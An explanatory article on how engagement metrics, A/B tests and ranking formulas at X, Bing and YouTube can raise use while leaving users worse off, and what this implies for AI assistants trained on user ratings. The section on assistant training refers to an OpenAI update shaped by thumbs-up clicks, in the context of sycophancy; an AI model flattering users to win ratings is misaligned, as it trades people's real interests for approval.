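# Engagement and user wellbeing: what recommender experiments found, and what they predict for AI assistants

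## What do online platforms test, and what do their measures capture?

Engagement is the use of an online service that its servers record, such as clicks, comments, messages and minutes spent. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes over weeks or longer, including mood, relationships, health and progress towards their own goals. Video and social platforms can count engagement within seconds, and since the 2000s they have run thousands of experiments to raise it. Some of the changes that raised clicks or revenue served users worse. Companies that make AI assistants such as ChatGPT now collect user ratings and track how much people use the product, and at least one has trained a model on the ratings. Assistants might therefore change in the same way feeds did, and judging whether they will requires knowing how feeds work and how platforms test them.

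### How a recommender orders a feed

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items, such as videos or posts, that each user sees. On X, formerly Twitter, the process starts again each time a user opens the "For You" feed. One part of the system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches for posts from everyone else, cutting millions of candidates to a small sample. A neural network named Phoenix then estimates, for this user and each remaining post, the probability of a long list of actions: a like, a reply, a copied link, a long look, a block, a report. To turn these estimates into one order, X multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

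score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

A recommender's ranking objective is the quantity that engineers build it to maximise. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, describes the core of a typical ranking system as a weighted sum of predicted actions, to which the full system often adds hundreds of further terms. The platform X uses an objective of this form.

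X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade-press account, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for sharing a post by copying its link. The negative weights are much larger: −43.2 for pressing "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take that action. The chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like, so a report needs a large weight to have any influence. Some readers wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes, and Social Media Today wrote of "points per action". X's developers added a note to the code on 14 August to correct this misreading.

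As an example with invented probabilities, suppose a holiday photo has a 4% chance of a like from a given user, a 0.2% chance of a reply and a 0.002% chance of a report. Its score on those three terms is 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 5 − 0.00002 × 234, or about 0.025. A provocative political post has half the chance of a like (2%), five times the chance of a reply (1%) and twice the chance of a report (0.004%). It scores about 0.051, so it ranks above the photo whether the replies are friendly or hostile. The order would flip only if the user were more than seven times as likely to report the political post as the photo.

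X then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, and reorders the list so that neighbouring posts differ. According to Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

Platforms rank posts by predicted engagement because it keeps people on the site. Twitter kept one group of users on a mostly chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 paper cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of ranking by predicted engagement, because the ordinary feed also used quality filters and other ranking terms. It is much less clear how platforms should weight the different predictions. They often want the weights that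 bring the most users back over the long run, but finding these through experiments takes many large, long experiments, and estimates from past behaviour mix up the effect of the feed with differences between users.

### How an A/B test works

In an A/B test, a company shows randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. The control group keeps the existing version, and the treatment group gets a change, such as a new weight in the ranking formula or a new shade of blue. A pseudo-random rule assigns each user to a group and keeps them there on every visit. The treatment effect is the average of some measure in the treatment group minus its average in the control group.

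Random assignment matters because users who differ in one respect usually differ in others. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook on online experiments, gives the example of Microsoft's Office 365, where subscribers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. Heavy users encounter more crashes and also have more reason to stay, so the crashes themselves aren't what keeps them subscribed. Random assignment avoids this problem because, on average, it puts the same proportion of heavy users in each group.

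Two groups will still differ slightly by chance. The standard error measures how large such chance differences tend to be. For an average, it is the standard deviation of the measure across users divided by the square root of the number of users, so quadrupling the number of users halves it. If the treatment effect is about twice its standard error or more, the team usually accepts it as real. These tests are therefore large. In an example that Microsoft's search engine Bing (2013) gave of its own practice, 10% of users get the change, another 10% serve as the control, and the test runs for two weeks.

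Before the test starts, the team picks a primary metric, the number it will use to decide whether to ship the change. Kohavi, Tang and Xu call it the overall evaluation criterion. A good one responds within a week or two and also drives the company's long-term goals, but few numbers do both. Profit fails because a firm can raise this month's profit by raising prices and lose its customers next year. The team therefore settles for a proxy metric, a quick measure that stands in for something slow or hard to measure. It also sets guardrail metrics, which must not get worse even if the primary metric improves. Software crashes are the standard example.

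One Bing test used both kinds of metric. In 2012 an employee suggested moving the first line of an advertisement's text into its headline. The idea waited more than six months because nobody expected much of it. Within hours of the test's start, an automatic alarm went off because revenue was suspiciously high, which usually means a bug such as double billing. But the gain was valid. Revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the measures of user experience did not significantly worsen.

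Surprises on that scale come once every few years. Only about a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year, according to the textbook. With that many experiments, changes that improve the primary metric accumulate, and so do the effects of any error in that metric.

"Maximising engagement" can mean several things, and Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels. A ranking formula contains predicted clicks. A launch decision depends on the measured change in clicks or views over one or two weeks. A team's half-year target may be the change in daily users against a holdout, a group that the company keeps on the old version for months to measure long-term effects. The company as a whole reports total daily users or revenue. A platform may put clicks in its formula and still reject a change that raises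 clicks but drives people away, if its test runs long enough to show that they leave. Some firms try to shorten the wait with a surrogate index, a prediction of the long-term outcome from several short-term measures.

### Engagement, retention, satisfaction and wellbeing

Retention and satisfaction are different things, though people in the industry often use the words interchangeably. Retention is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. Satisfaction is what users say about an experience in a survey or rating.

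| Measure | Who observes it | How soon | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | The platform, in its logs | Seconds to days | Whether the user was glad of the time |
| Retention | The platform, in its logs | A day to several months | Why the user came back: value, habit or the lack of an alternative |
| Satisfaction | The user, when asked | Minutes to days | People who do not answer, and effects the user has not noticed |
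| Wellbeing | The user and those close to them; researchers, through repeated questionnaires | Weeks to years | Which part of any change the product caused |

Platforms have plenty of engagement data, but it is hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys likes the ceremony, the artist or the dress. Passive signals are even harder to interpret. After Twitter released an earlier ranking formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted with approval that the formula apparently did not use predicted pauses over a post, which would have favoured "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". By August 2026, the actions that Phoenix predicts included a long look at a post. That month, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article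 from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reported a study which found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

Platforms measure satisfaction by surveying a small random sample of users and training a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. YouTube, which gives long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its recommender's two goals, lists survey responses among its signals, along with watch history, likes and "not interested" clicks. The predictions are rough. One platform at the 2024 workshop reported a typical correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Survey wording also matters. Nearly everyone picks 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so one YouTube survey used options running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to distinguish better among high ratings.

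Wellbeing is the hardest outcome to change in a test, or at least the hardest to detect a change in. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift broad measures of wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By the standard sample-size formula, detecting an effect of exactly 0.05 takes about 6,300 completed questionnaires in each group, and an effect of 0.01 takes about 157,000. A two-week launch test will usually find no effect, which is weak evidence that there was none. A test that randomises individuals also cannot measure effects that reach everyone at once, such as a ranking change altering what publishers choose to write.

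### The Bing bug

A bug in a Bing experiment produced the best-known demonstration that these measures can move in opposite directions. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that the bug gave the treatment group very poor search results. Even so, two measures that Microsoft's executives used to judge the search engine improved, with distinct queries per user rising by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%.

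People who did not find what they wanted searched again, which raised the query count. The advertisements had not got worse, so they looked better beside the bad results, and people clicked on them more. If the team had treated either number as its primary metric, it would have shipped the bug. The authors remark that the figures, taken at face value, implied that "we would intentionally degrade quality to raise query share and revenue".

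To find a better metric, the team took the query count apart. The number of distinct queries in a month is the product of three terms:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The team wanted to increase sessions per user, a measure of retention, because it reasoned that satisfied users come back more often. A session here begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't be used to compare groups in an experiment, because the design fixes the size of each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, because it may rise when people are struggling and fall either when they find the answer sooner or when they give up.

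Suppose a user has ten search sessions a month and makes two queries in each, for a total of 20. If bad results raise the average to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22, a gain of 10%. If the user then grows tired of the bad results and has only nine sessions the next month, the total falls to 19.8, lower than at the start. A test that ran for only the first two weeks would measure the gain and miss the later loss.

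Kohavi and colleagues' account of the bug gives no figure for sessions per user, so the case for that metric rests on the reasoning above and not on a measured fall. The metric also hardly moves. According to Kohavi's *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, the effects of most Bing experiments on it cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25%, and a reported gain of 2% would be so improbable that the team would look for a mistake. This leaves product teams under pressure to show results with a responsive measure that can mislead them and a more trustworthy one that rarely moves.

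Bing was not going to ship broken search results on purpose, but a milder version of the same error is easier to miss. Greg Linden, who built recommendation features at Amazon, recalled in a blog post on the Bing paper that pop-up ads had won Amazon's A/B tests (Linden, 2012). He wrote that Amazon kept the ads for months, until it could show that they were reducing customers' goodwill and, over the longer run, revenue.

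### How companies train an assistant

An AI assistant writes each response afresh instead of ranking existing posts, so its makers have to shape the model that does the writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a base model, a large neural network trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Such a model can continue a passage fluently but does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI then trains it on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or earlier models, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

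The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes several responses to a prompt and OpenAI scores them with reward signals. Each signal is a number for a quality OpenAI wants, such as whether the response is correct, helpful or safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, or whether users like it. Training adjusts the network so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI writes that the set of signals "and their relative weighting" shapes the resulting behaviour. The weights therefore play much the same role as X's 0.5 for a like, though OpenAI does not publish its numbers.

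OpenAI trained an April 2025 update to ChatGPT partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that users leave under its answers. These clicks measure satisfaction just after the answer, and only among users who choose to click. Someone who asks whether to leave a job can judge at once whether the reply was clear and kind, but may take a year to learn whether the advice was good, which a click made at the time can't reflect. Before release, OpenAI also runs an A/B test of each new model on a small share of users, comparing thumbs ratings, choices between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use.

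## Why can a change that raises use leave users worse off?

The Bing bug raised the number of searches because the search engine was no longer working properly. Feeds are a harder case, because their use can rise while everything works as the engineers intended. Companies usually welcome such a rise, assuming that people who watch more like what they are getting. This inference relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. According to Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, the dominant way of evaluating recommenders still treats users' behaviour as the truth about their satisfaction.

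The inference from higher use to better-off users can fail in at least five ways. A feed can tempt people to keep scrolling for longer than they wanted to. Use can build a habit that raises later use. A company that keeps every change that raises its metric will also keep those that raise it for bad reasons. Users take time to learn that a product has got worse, so a short test may end before they react. And some of the harm falls on people the test doesn't measure.

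### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". The user goes through a feed one item at a time. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay.

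Four numbers describe the situation. The probability that system 1 carries the user on to the next item is p, which the authors call "moreishness", after the quality that makes people reach for another crisp. The probability that system 2 still wants more after any given item is q. While system 2 wants more, an item is worth v to it on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. System 2 therefore wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that it gains nothing, but system 1 keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items:

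session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all, and the session length is zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. The user then wants ten items and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens when the platform makes the feed more tempting (a higher p) or more interesting (a higher q).

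| Feed | p | q | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| More interesting | 0.5 | 0.923 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Still more tempting | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

An A/B test of either the second or the third feed would record a 27% rise in session length. One of these feeds cuts the value of the visit by three quarters and the other raises it by more than a third, but the platform can't tell from session length alone which one it has. The last row is the model's explanation of why people use an app heavily and then abruptly delete it. As p rises, sessions lengthen to 15 items, where the visit is worth nothing to the user, and any further rise in p drives the user away. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only temptation changes, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user with zero net value.

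Engagement can mislead even when p is zero. A user who needs one short instructional video may watch a long series of them if that is what the platform offers, much as Bing's users typed extra queries to find what they wanted.

Engagement is sometimes a good guide. If no feed available to the platform is very tempting, and items are worth about the same on all of them, longer sessions mostly mean that system 2 wanted more. Kleinberg and colleagues put a limit on the loss from picking the feed with the longest sessions. If p never exceeds 0.05 and v always stays within 0.02 of 1.5, a user whose best feed gives ten-item sessions loses at most about 0.5 out of a possible 5. A somewhat more tempting feed can even be the better one if the items that appeal to system 1 are also more valuable to system 2.

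This model contains no data, and nobody has measured p for a real feed this way. It shows that greed isn't needed to explain the problem, since the platform in the model aims only to make its users happy and still fails. The model also optimistically assumes that users know, on average, what a visit is worth to them. People who overestimate it would keep coming back, and then even retention would give no warning. Some applied work is similarly cautious. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates how much viewing Netflix's recommender adds, but makes no precise claims about viewers' welfare because several mechanisms with different implications could explain the same choices.

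### Habit and self-control

In the second row of the table, the user did not want 4 of the 14 items. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021) estimated the equivalent share for real phone use. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so its "social media" total includes ordinary browsing.

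"Digital Addiction" defines addiction as the combination of habit formation, in which use today raises the demand for use tomorrow, and a self-control problem, in which people use more today than they would have chosen in advance. Its experiment used a separate randomised treatment to detect each.

To test for habit, the researchers paid one group $2.50 for each hour it cut from its use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes a day less. To test self-control, they gave one group an optional tool for setting daily time limits on each app, which most people could not override on the spot. Of that group, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

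The full effect of self-control problems is larger than the 22 minutes, because each day's excess use also strengthens the habit, which raises the next day's use. When Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model, they estimated that people without self-control problems would use these apps 48 minutes less per day, a reduction of 31%.

That estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade. The participants had chosen to join the study, and the surveys walked them through setting limits, which probably raised take-up. The experiment also ran at the start of the pandemic. Reweighting the sample to look more like the US population made the estimate larger. The estimate is an average, and the effect varied widely. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, put it below 10 minutes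 a day for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%. They add that short-form video has grown dramatically since 2020, so the figure for today's feeds could differ.

Habit makes retention harder to interpret. Bing's team took frequent return visits as a sign of satisfaction, but people also return out of habit. A habit can be harmless, since it may reflect growing skill or interest. But when the habit grows out of use that people would rather have avoided, a rise in return visits is a bad sign.

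### What the metric selects

A company can build a tempting feed without intending to. Suppose a product team tests a hundred ideas in a year and ships those that lengthen sessions. Some of the shipped changes will be like the third row of the table and some like the second. The team has no reason to look into why each change lengthened sessions, so the product accumulates both kinds.

A recommender makes the same kind of selection much faster, because it keeps adjusting to what each user watches. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which this adjustment worked against the purpose of a change. In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to discourage late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under thirty seconds telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. Between 1 a.m.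 and 5 a.m., the platform slightly raised these clips' ranking scores for a random 10% of users, until each user had received one.

Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and total use by 2.18%. The increase in use lasted for weeks after the platform removed the bonus. The study's explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have watched. The clips provided new data on how those users responded to celebrities, and the system then recommended more celebrity videos. It did not account for sleep, because its score combines predictions of actions such as viewing time, likes and shares.

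The study does not establish that anyone was worse off. Luo and colleagues describe the change as a better match between videos and tastes, and it may have been one. They measured use, so we don't know whether viewers slept less or regretted the late nights. The size of the effect also calls for some caution, because the paper is a preprint and fewer than a fifth of the users in the treatment group received a reminder. The experiment does illustrate how the platform's aim for the campaign got lost. The ranking objective did not include sleep, so a message about sleep could affect later recommendations only through what people watched.

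### What users learn

People also adapt to products. An app that sends a notification for every trivial event will get more opens in the first week, but then some users will learn that the notifications aren't worth reading. The same can happen with ads. Suppose a page shows ten ads and users click on 1% of them, which gives 0.10 clicks per visit. Adding two ads raises that to 0.12, so a two-week test shows a 20% gain. If users gradually learn to look past the ads and the click rate falls to 0.8%, the page gets 0.096 clicks per visit, fewer than before the change. Researchers call this learned inattention ad blindness, and Google has run long experiments on its search ads to measure it.

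This kind of learning can hurt the company as much as the user, as it did with Amazon's pop-ups, so a firm that waits long enough has a reason to correct the mistake. But waiting only helps if unhappy users change their behaviour enough for the firm to notice, and they may not. Since 2013 Meta has kept a randomly chosen group of users who see no ads on Facebook or Instagram. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) compares them with users who see the normal number. The ads reduced use by only 2.0 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.62 on Instagram, but the paper estimates that they cost the average user the equivalent of 70 cents a day on Facebook and 20 cents on Instagram. The researchers worked on Meta's behalf in an antitrust case in which some of this research appeared, although Meta did not fund the paper. If that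 estimate is right, a platform can make its users worse off every day and lose very little of their time.

### Costs to other people

Some people keep an app because everyone around them has it. To measure this, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 US college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2023). They asked first about giving up the app alone, then about giving it up while the other participating students on campus did the same, and finally how much students would value switching it off for everyone, themselves included. The researchers used a method that rewards honest answers, and told students that the campus-wide shutdown would go ahead if two-thirds of their university signed up.

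*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a summary from the Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution, gives later figures for TikTok. Users valued their own access at $55 on average while others stayed on the app, and at $39 once others had left. Yet the same users would have paid $24 to switch the app off for the whole campus, and the average including non-users was $43.

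Students who used an app they wished did not exist most often said they stayed because they feared missing out. To check that students were not simply expressing a dislike of technology companies, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same procedure with map apps, and the value of keeping those for everyone remained clearly positive. The participants were college students, whose social lives may depend on social media more than most people's do. They also put the chance that the researchers would really carry out the Instagram shutdown at about 45%.

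A student who would pay to be rid of TikTok but is afraid to be the only one to quit looks like any other retained user in the platform's logs. A standard A/B test also misses this social pressure, because the pressure raises use in both groups. People who have left the platform produce no data. Companies can even gain by making life harder for people who stay away. One proposed example is Apple's green message bubbles, which mark texts exchanged with people who don't own an iPhone.

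### Do people choose what they value?

One objection to the claim that more use can leave people worse off is that they choose to keep scrolling when they could close the app. Regret is easy to express in a survey, and people also tell researchers that they should exercise more and save for retirement. It is far from obvious that people judge last night's videos better when they regret them at breakfast than when they were enjoying them at midnight. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the user's "actual" ones. A platform that made the same assumption would be imposing on users its own view of how they should spend their time.

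Estimates of what social media apps are worth to users strengthen the objection. Goodman and colleagues offered users payments to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram and used their responses to work out how much they valued the apps. The value averaged about $3.40 a day for Facebook and $2.10 for Instagram, well above the estimated cost of the ads.

Users' regret also shows up in their choices. Participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues voluntarily set limits on their own use, and gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the limit-setting tool for three more weeks. When they compared a bonus for cutting use with a fixed payment, 24% valued the bonus more and said this was because it would push them to cut down. Taking their regret seriously therefore doesn't mean overruling them. They made one choice in advance and another in the moment, and a platform's logs contain only the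 second.

This reply applies only to people who regret their use. About 42% of the participants wanted no change in how much they used their phones, and a feed redesigned for the others might well be worse for this group. The average harm is also modest. Allcott and colleagues value the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or 22 cents a day, a small fraction of what Goodman and colleagues think Facebook alone is worth. Paying people to cut down raised their overall wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, similar to the effect of a four-week break from Facebook in an earlier experiment. Most of the gain came from better concentration, and happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

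Allcott and colleagues say that overuse does not mean social media harms its users overall, and the objection is right on that point. But an A/B test compares Facebook's current feed with a slightly different one, not with having no Facebook, and a service worth $3.40 a day can still get worse with its next update. The dollar values also assume that everyone else's use stays the same, so they include whatever people would pay to avoid missing out.

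Allcott and colleagues propose judging individual features by asking what people would choose beforehand. Some features that raise time spent are entertaining enough that users would want to allow themselves more time in future, while others make them want to restrict it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could survey users on how long they meant to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed, since in their model the difference depends only on p. They warn against simply minimising that difference, because it is zero for anyone who never opens the app.

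## What did YouTube learn from optimising for views and watch time?

Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations at YouTube in early 2011, and much of what the public knows about the company's changes of objective comes from him. His 2021 post on YouTube's blog, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, describes how the company moved from counting clicks to counting minutes watched, and later to counting the minutes that viewers rated highly.

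### Views

By Goodrow's account in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, his team prioritised video views over every other metric when he arrived. It applied machine learning to the recommender to maximise clicks, and views rose fast. This seemed like a success until the team studied what people did after they clicked and found that many hopped from one video to the next without finishing any.

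Part of the reason was that the system often recommended the wrong video. Someone who searched for footage of a recent fight might click on a video with a punch in the thumbnail and a knockout in the title, and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would then try another video, and perhaps a third, and the system counted each failed attempt as a view. Bing's broken search results had raised the number of queries in the same way, but YouTube's recommender was working as designed.

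Ranking by clicks also rewarded people for making such videos. Viewers decide whether to click based on the title and thumbnail, which the uploader controls. In 2012 WNYC Studios interviewed Goodrow about the "Reply Girls", uploaders who had learned to exploit the ranking system. After YouTube stopped ranking by clicks, one creator phoned Goodrow to complain that he had quit his job to make these videos and could no longer pay his mortgage.

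### Watch time

In March 2012, YouTube announced that watch time would replace clicks as the deciding factor in recommendations. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared ranking by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. The company had found that time watched was one of the best indicators of a viewer's engagement. The change took effect on 15 March, and daily views fell by about 20%.

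Goodrow says he swung between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising. YouTube had publicised its view counts, but it also had a commercial reason to accept the fall in views, because people who watch for longer see more advertisements. The change is therefore weak evidence about whether YouTube would accept a loss of revenue for its viewers' sake.

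The fall in views was so sudden that the new ranking almost certainly caused it. The evidence that people were getting more out of YouTube is weaker. Business Insider cites an AdWeek figure that average watch time reached four minutes by May, up from one minute a year earlier, but other changes to the site during that year could also have contributed.

That September, YouTube explained the new objective to creators in more detail. The system favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever the viewer watched next. Cutting a video short so that more people finished it would not help, and neither would padding it out. YouTube wrote that more viewing "signals to us that they're happier with the content". This is the revealed-preference inference again, applied to session length. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a long session can mean either that the feed is interesting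 or that it is tempting, and session length alone is not enough to tell which.

YouTube also wanted to grow. Its viewers were watching over 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million a day, and the company compared this with the several hours of television an average household watched daily. It later set a target of a billion hours a day by 2016.

In the WNYC interview, Goodrow defended watch time with a comparison to buying a camera. A salesperson can tell you which model most people buy, but it would be better to know how much customers liked the camera once they had it. This is a good argument against counting clicks but a weaker one for watch time, because watching a video to the end doesn't show how much the viewer liked it. A shop would find that out by surveying its customers, and YouTube next surveyed its viewers.

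### Valued watch time

Goodrow's blog post gives his own behaviour as an example of the problem. He sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking on the same site. YouTube's answer was valued watch time, which the company calculates in three steps:

1. It asks some viewers to rate a video they watched from one to five stars, and asks for the reason behind a very low or a high rating.
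2. It counts the time spent on a video as valued only if the viewer gave it four or five stars.
3. It uses a model to predict the ratings of viewers it did not ask, and checks the predictions against survey answers that it kept out of the training data.

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. The recommender has one slot to fill and three videos to choose from. A video's expected watch time per showing is the chance of a click multiplied by the minutes watched after a click. Its expected valued watch time is that figure multiplied by the share of those minutes that viewers value.

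| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | Share of minutes valued | Watch time per showing (minutes) | Valued watch time per showing (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 30% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| B | 10% | 4 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| C | 10% | 6 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Ranking by clicks puts A in the slot, ranking by watch time puts C there, and ranking by valued watch time puts B there. Moving from A to C halves the views and triples the watch time, a more extreme version of what YouTube saw in March 2012. Moving from C to B more than doubles valued watch time, but total watch time falls by a third, and so does the time in which YouTube can show ads. Goodrow gives the 20% figure for the first change but no figure for the second change's effect on total watch time.

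The result also depends on how well the model predicts the ratings. Suppose it can't tell B from C and predicts that viewers will value 45% of the minutes for each. B then scores 0.18 and C scores 0.27, so C wins, just as it did under plain watch time. B wins only if its predicted share is more than one and a half times C's. The platform that reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers would often miss a gap of that size. With poor predictions, a ranking by valued watch time will look much like a ranking by watch time.

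The survey can also miss the regret that Goodrow described, because viewers rate one video at a time. Someone could give four stars to every video in a two-hour session and still wish they had gone to bed after the first video, but both hours would count as valued.

### Satisfied viewers, false videos

Surveys were already influencing YouTube's recommendations by 2017. Late that year, Reuters reported in a story carried by Arab News that a January update used a large, ongoing survey to find the videos people would call among the best they had recently watched. YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its users. One version asked viewers to rate a video from the past week on a five-point scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". The company also gave less weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, since people use them for different reasons.

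Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, told Reuters the idea came to him after watching some particularly good videos, including a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace. "There's nothing really in our data about how much I like this," he said. He worried that too many people felt their evenings on the site were wasted. Even so, Reuters described viewing time as YouTube's chief goal. Recommendations then accounted for 70% of it, up from 40% in early 2014.

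YouTube's executives acknowledged a weakness in the survey at the time. A viewer who believes the moon landing was a hoax may sincerely rate a video making that claim as one of the best of the week, and the system will then recommend it to more people. Better surveys would not fix this, because the viewer is accurately reporting their opinion of the video.

By 2019 YouTube was looking for a way to measure something besides viewers' opinions. Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, a Bloomberg story based on unnamed people familiar with the plans, that the company had introduced two internal metrics in the previous two years. One was the total time people spent on YouTube, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones. YouTube had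 not settled how to calculate quality watch time, but both metrics already influenced search results, advertising and payments to creators. YouTube declined to comment on them.

Executives had also begun to talk of rewarding "responsible" videos, and Bergen and Shaw explain why viewers' feedback could not identify them. On the five most recent videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, likes outnumbered dislikes by more than thirty to one. Most people who watch a channel already agree with it. Dislikes can mislead too, as when large numbers of users disliked YouTube's own review of 2018 to protest against its policies for creators.

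YouTube's solution was to have human evaluators use published guidelines to assess whether a video is accurate, misleading or potentially harmful. The company trains a model to extend their assessments to the whole site, then lowers the ranking of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, even if viewers enjoy them. Goodrow reports that after this began in 2019, the time Americans spent on borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to fell by 70%. He also says an earlier demotion of salacious, tabloid-style videos raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. If that figure is right, the old ranking promoted some videos that lowered total watch time.

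### Combining the measures

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google's engineers ranked the suggestions beside a YouTube video. One neural network made two groups of predictions for each of a few hundred candidates. The engagement group covered behaviour such as clicks and time spent, and the satisfaction group covered likes, ratings and dismissals. A formula then combined the predictions into a single score for ranking the videos, using weights that the engineers tuned by hand to do well on both engagement and satisfaction.

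X adds its weighted predictions together, whereas YouTube's formula multiplied them. In a sum, a video can make up for a low rating with a very high chance of a click. In a product, one prediction near zero pulls the whole score down. Zhao and colleagues don't publish their formula, but one of this general kind, applied to the three invented videos, would be:

score = watch time per showing × (share of minutes valued)^b

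The exponent b is the weight on satisfaction. At b = 0 the score is plain watch time and C comes first. At b = 1 the score is valued watch time and B comes first. The order changes at about b = 0.32, so an engineer who raises the weight from 0.3 to 0.35 changes which video people see, but can't tell from the data which value is correct.

The network's many predictions share most of its calculations, which saves computing but can make them less accurate when the behaviours are only loosely related. For example, people click on things they turn out not to like. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided part of the network into "experts", small sub-networks that each prediction can use to a different degree. They tested the design on live YouTube traffic against networks without experts, and measured the time people spent on recommended videos and the ratings they gave in surveys. The table gives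 the changes relative to the smaller network without experts.

| Network | Multiplications per prediction | Time on recommended videos | Survey ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experts, larger | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

Engagement and satisfaction both rose in every row, so improving one does not always reduce the other. A network that predicts people's reactions more accurately can find videos that improve both. Because the experiment compared networks, it doesn't show how much less people would watch if YouTube gave satisfaction more weight.

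Zhao and colleagues also had to correct for the recommender's influence on its own data. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, so a network trained on clicks will learn that the videos it already ranks highly are popular. They trained a small network to estimate how much of a click was due to the video's position, and left that part out when ranking. Time spent rose by 0.24%. They report no satisfaction result for this change.

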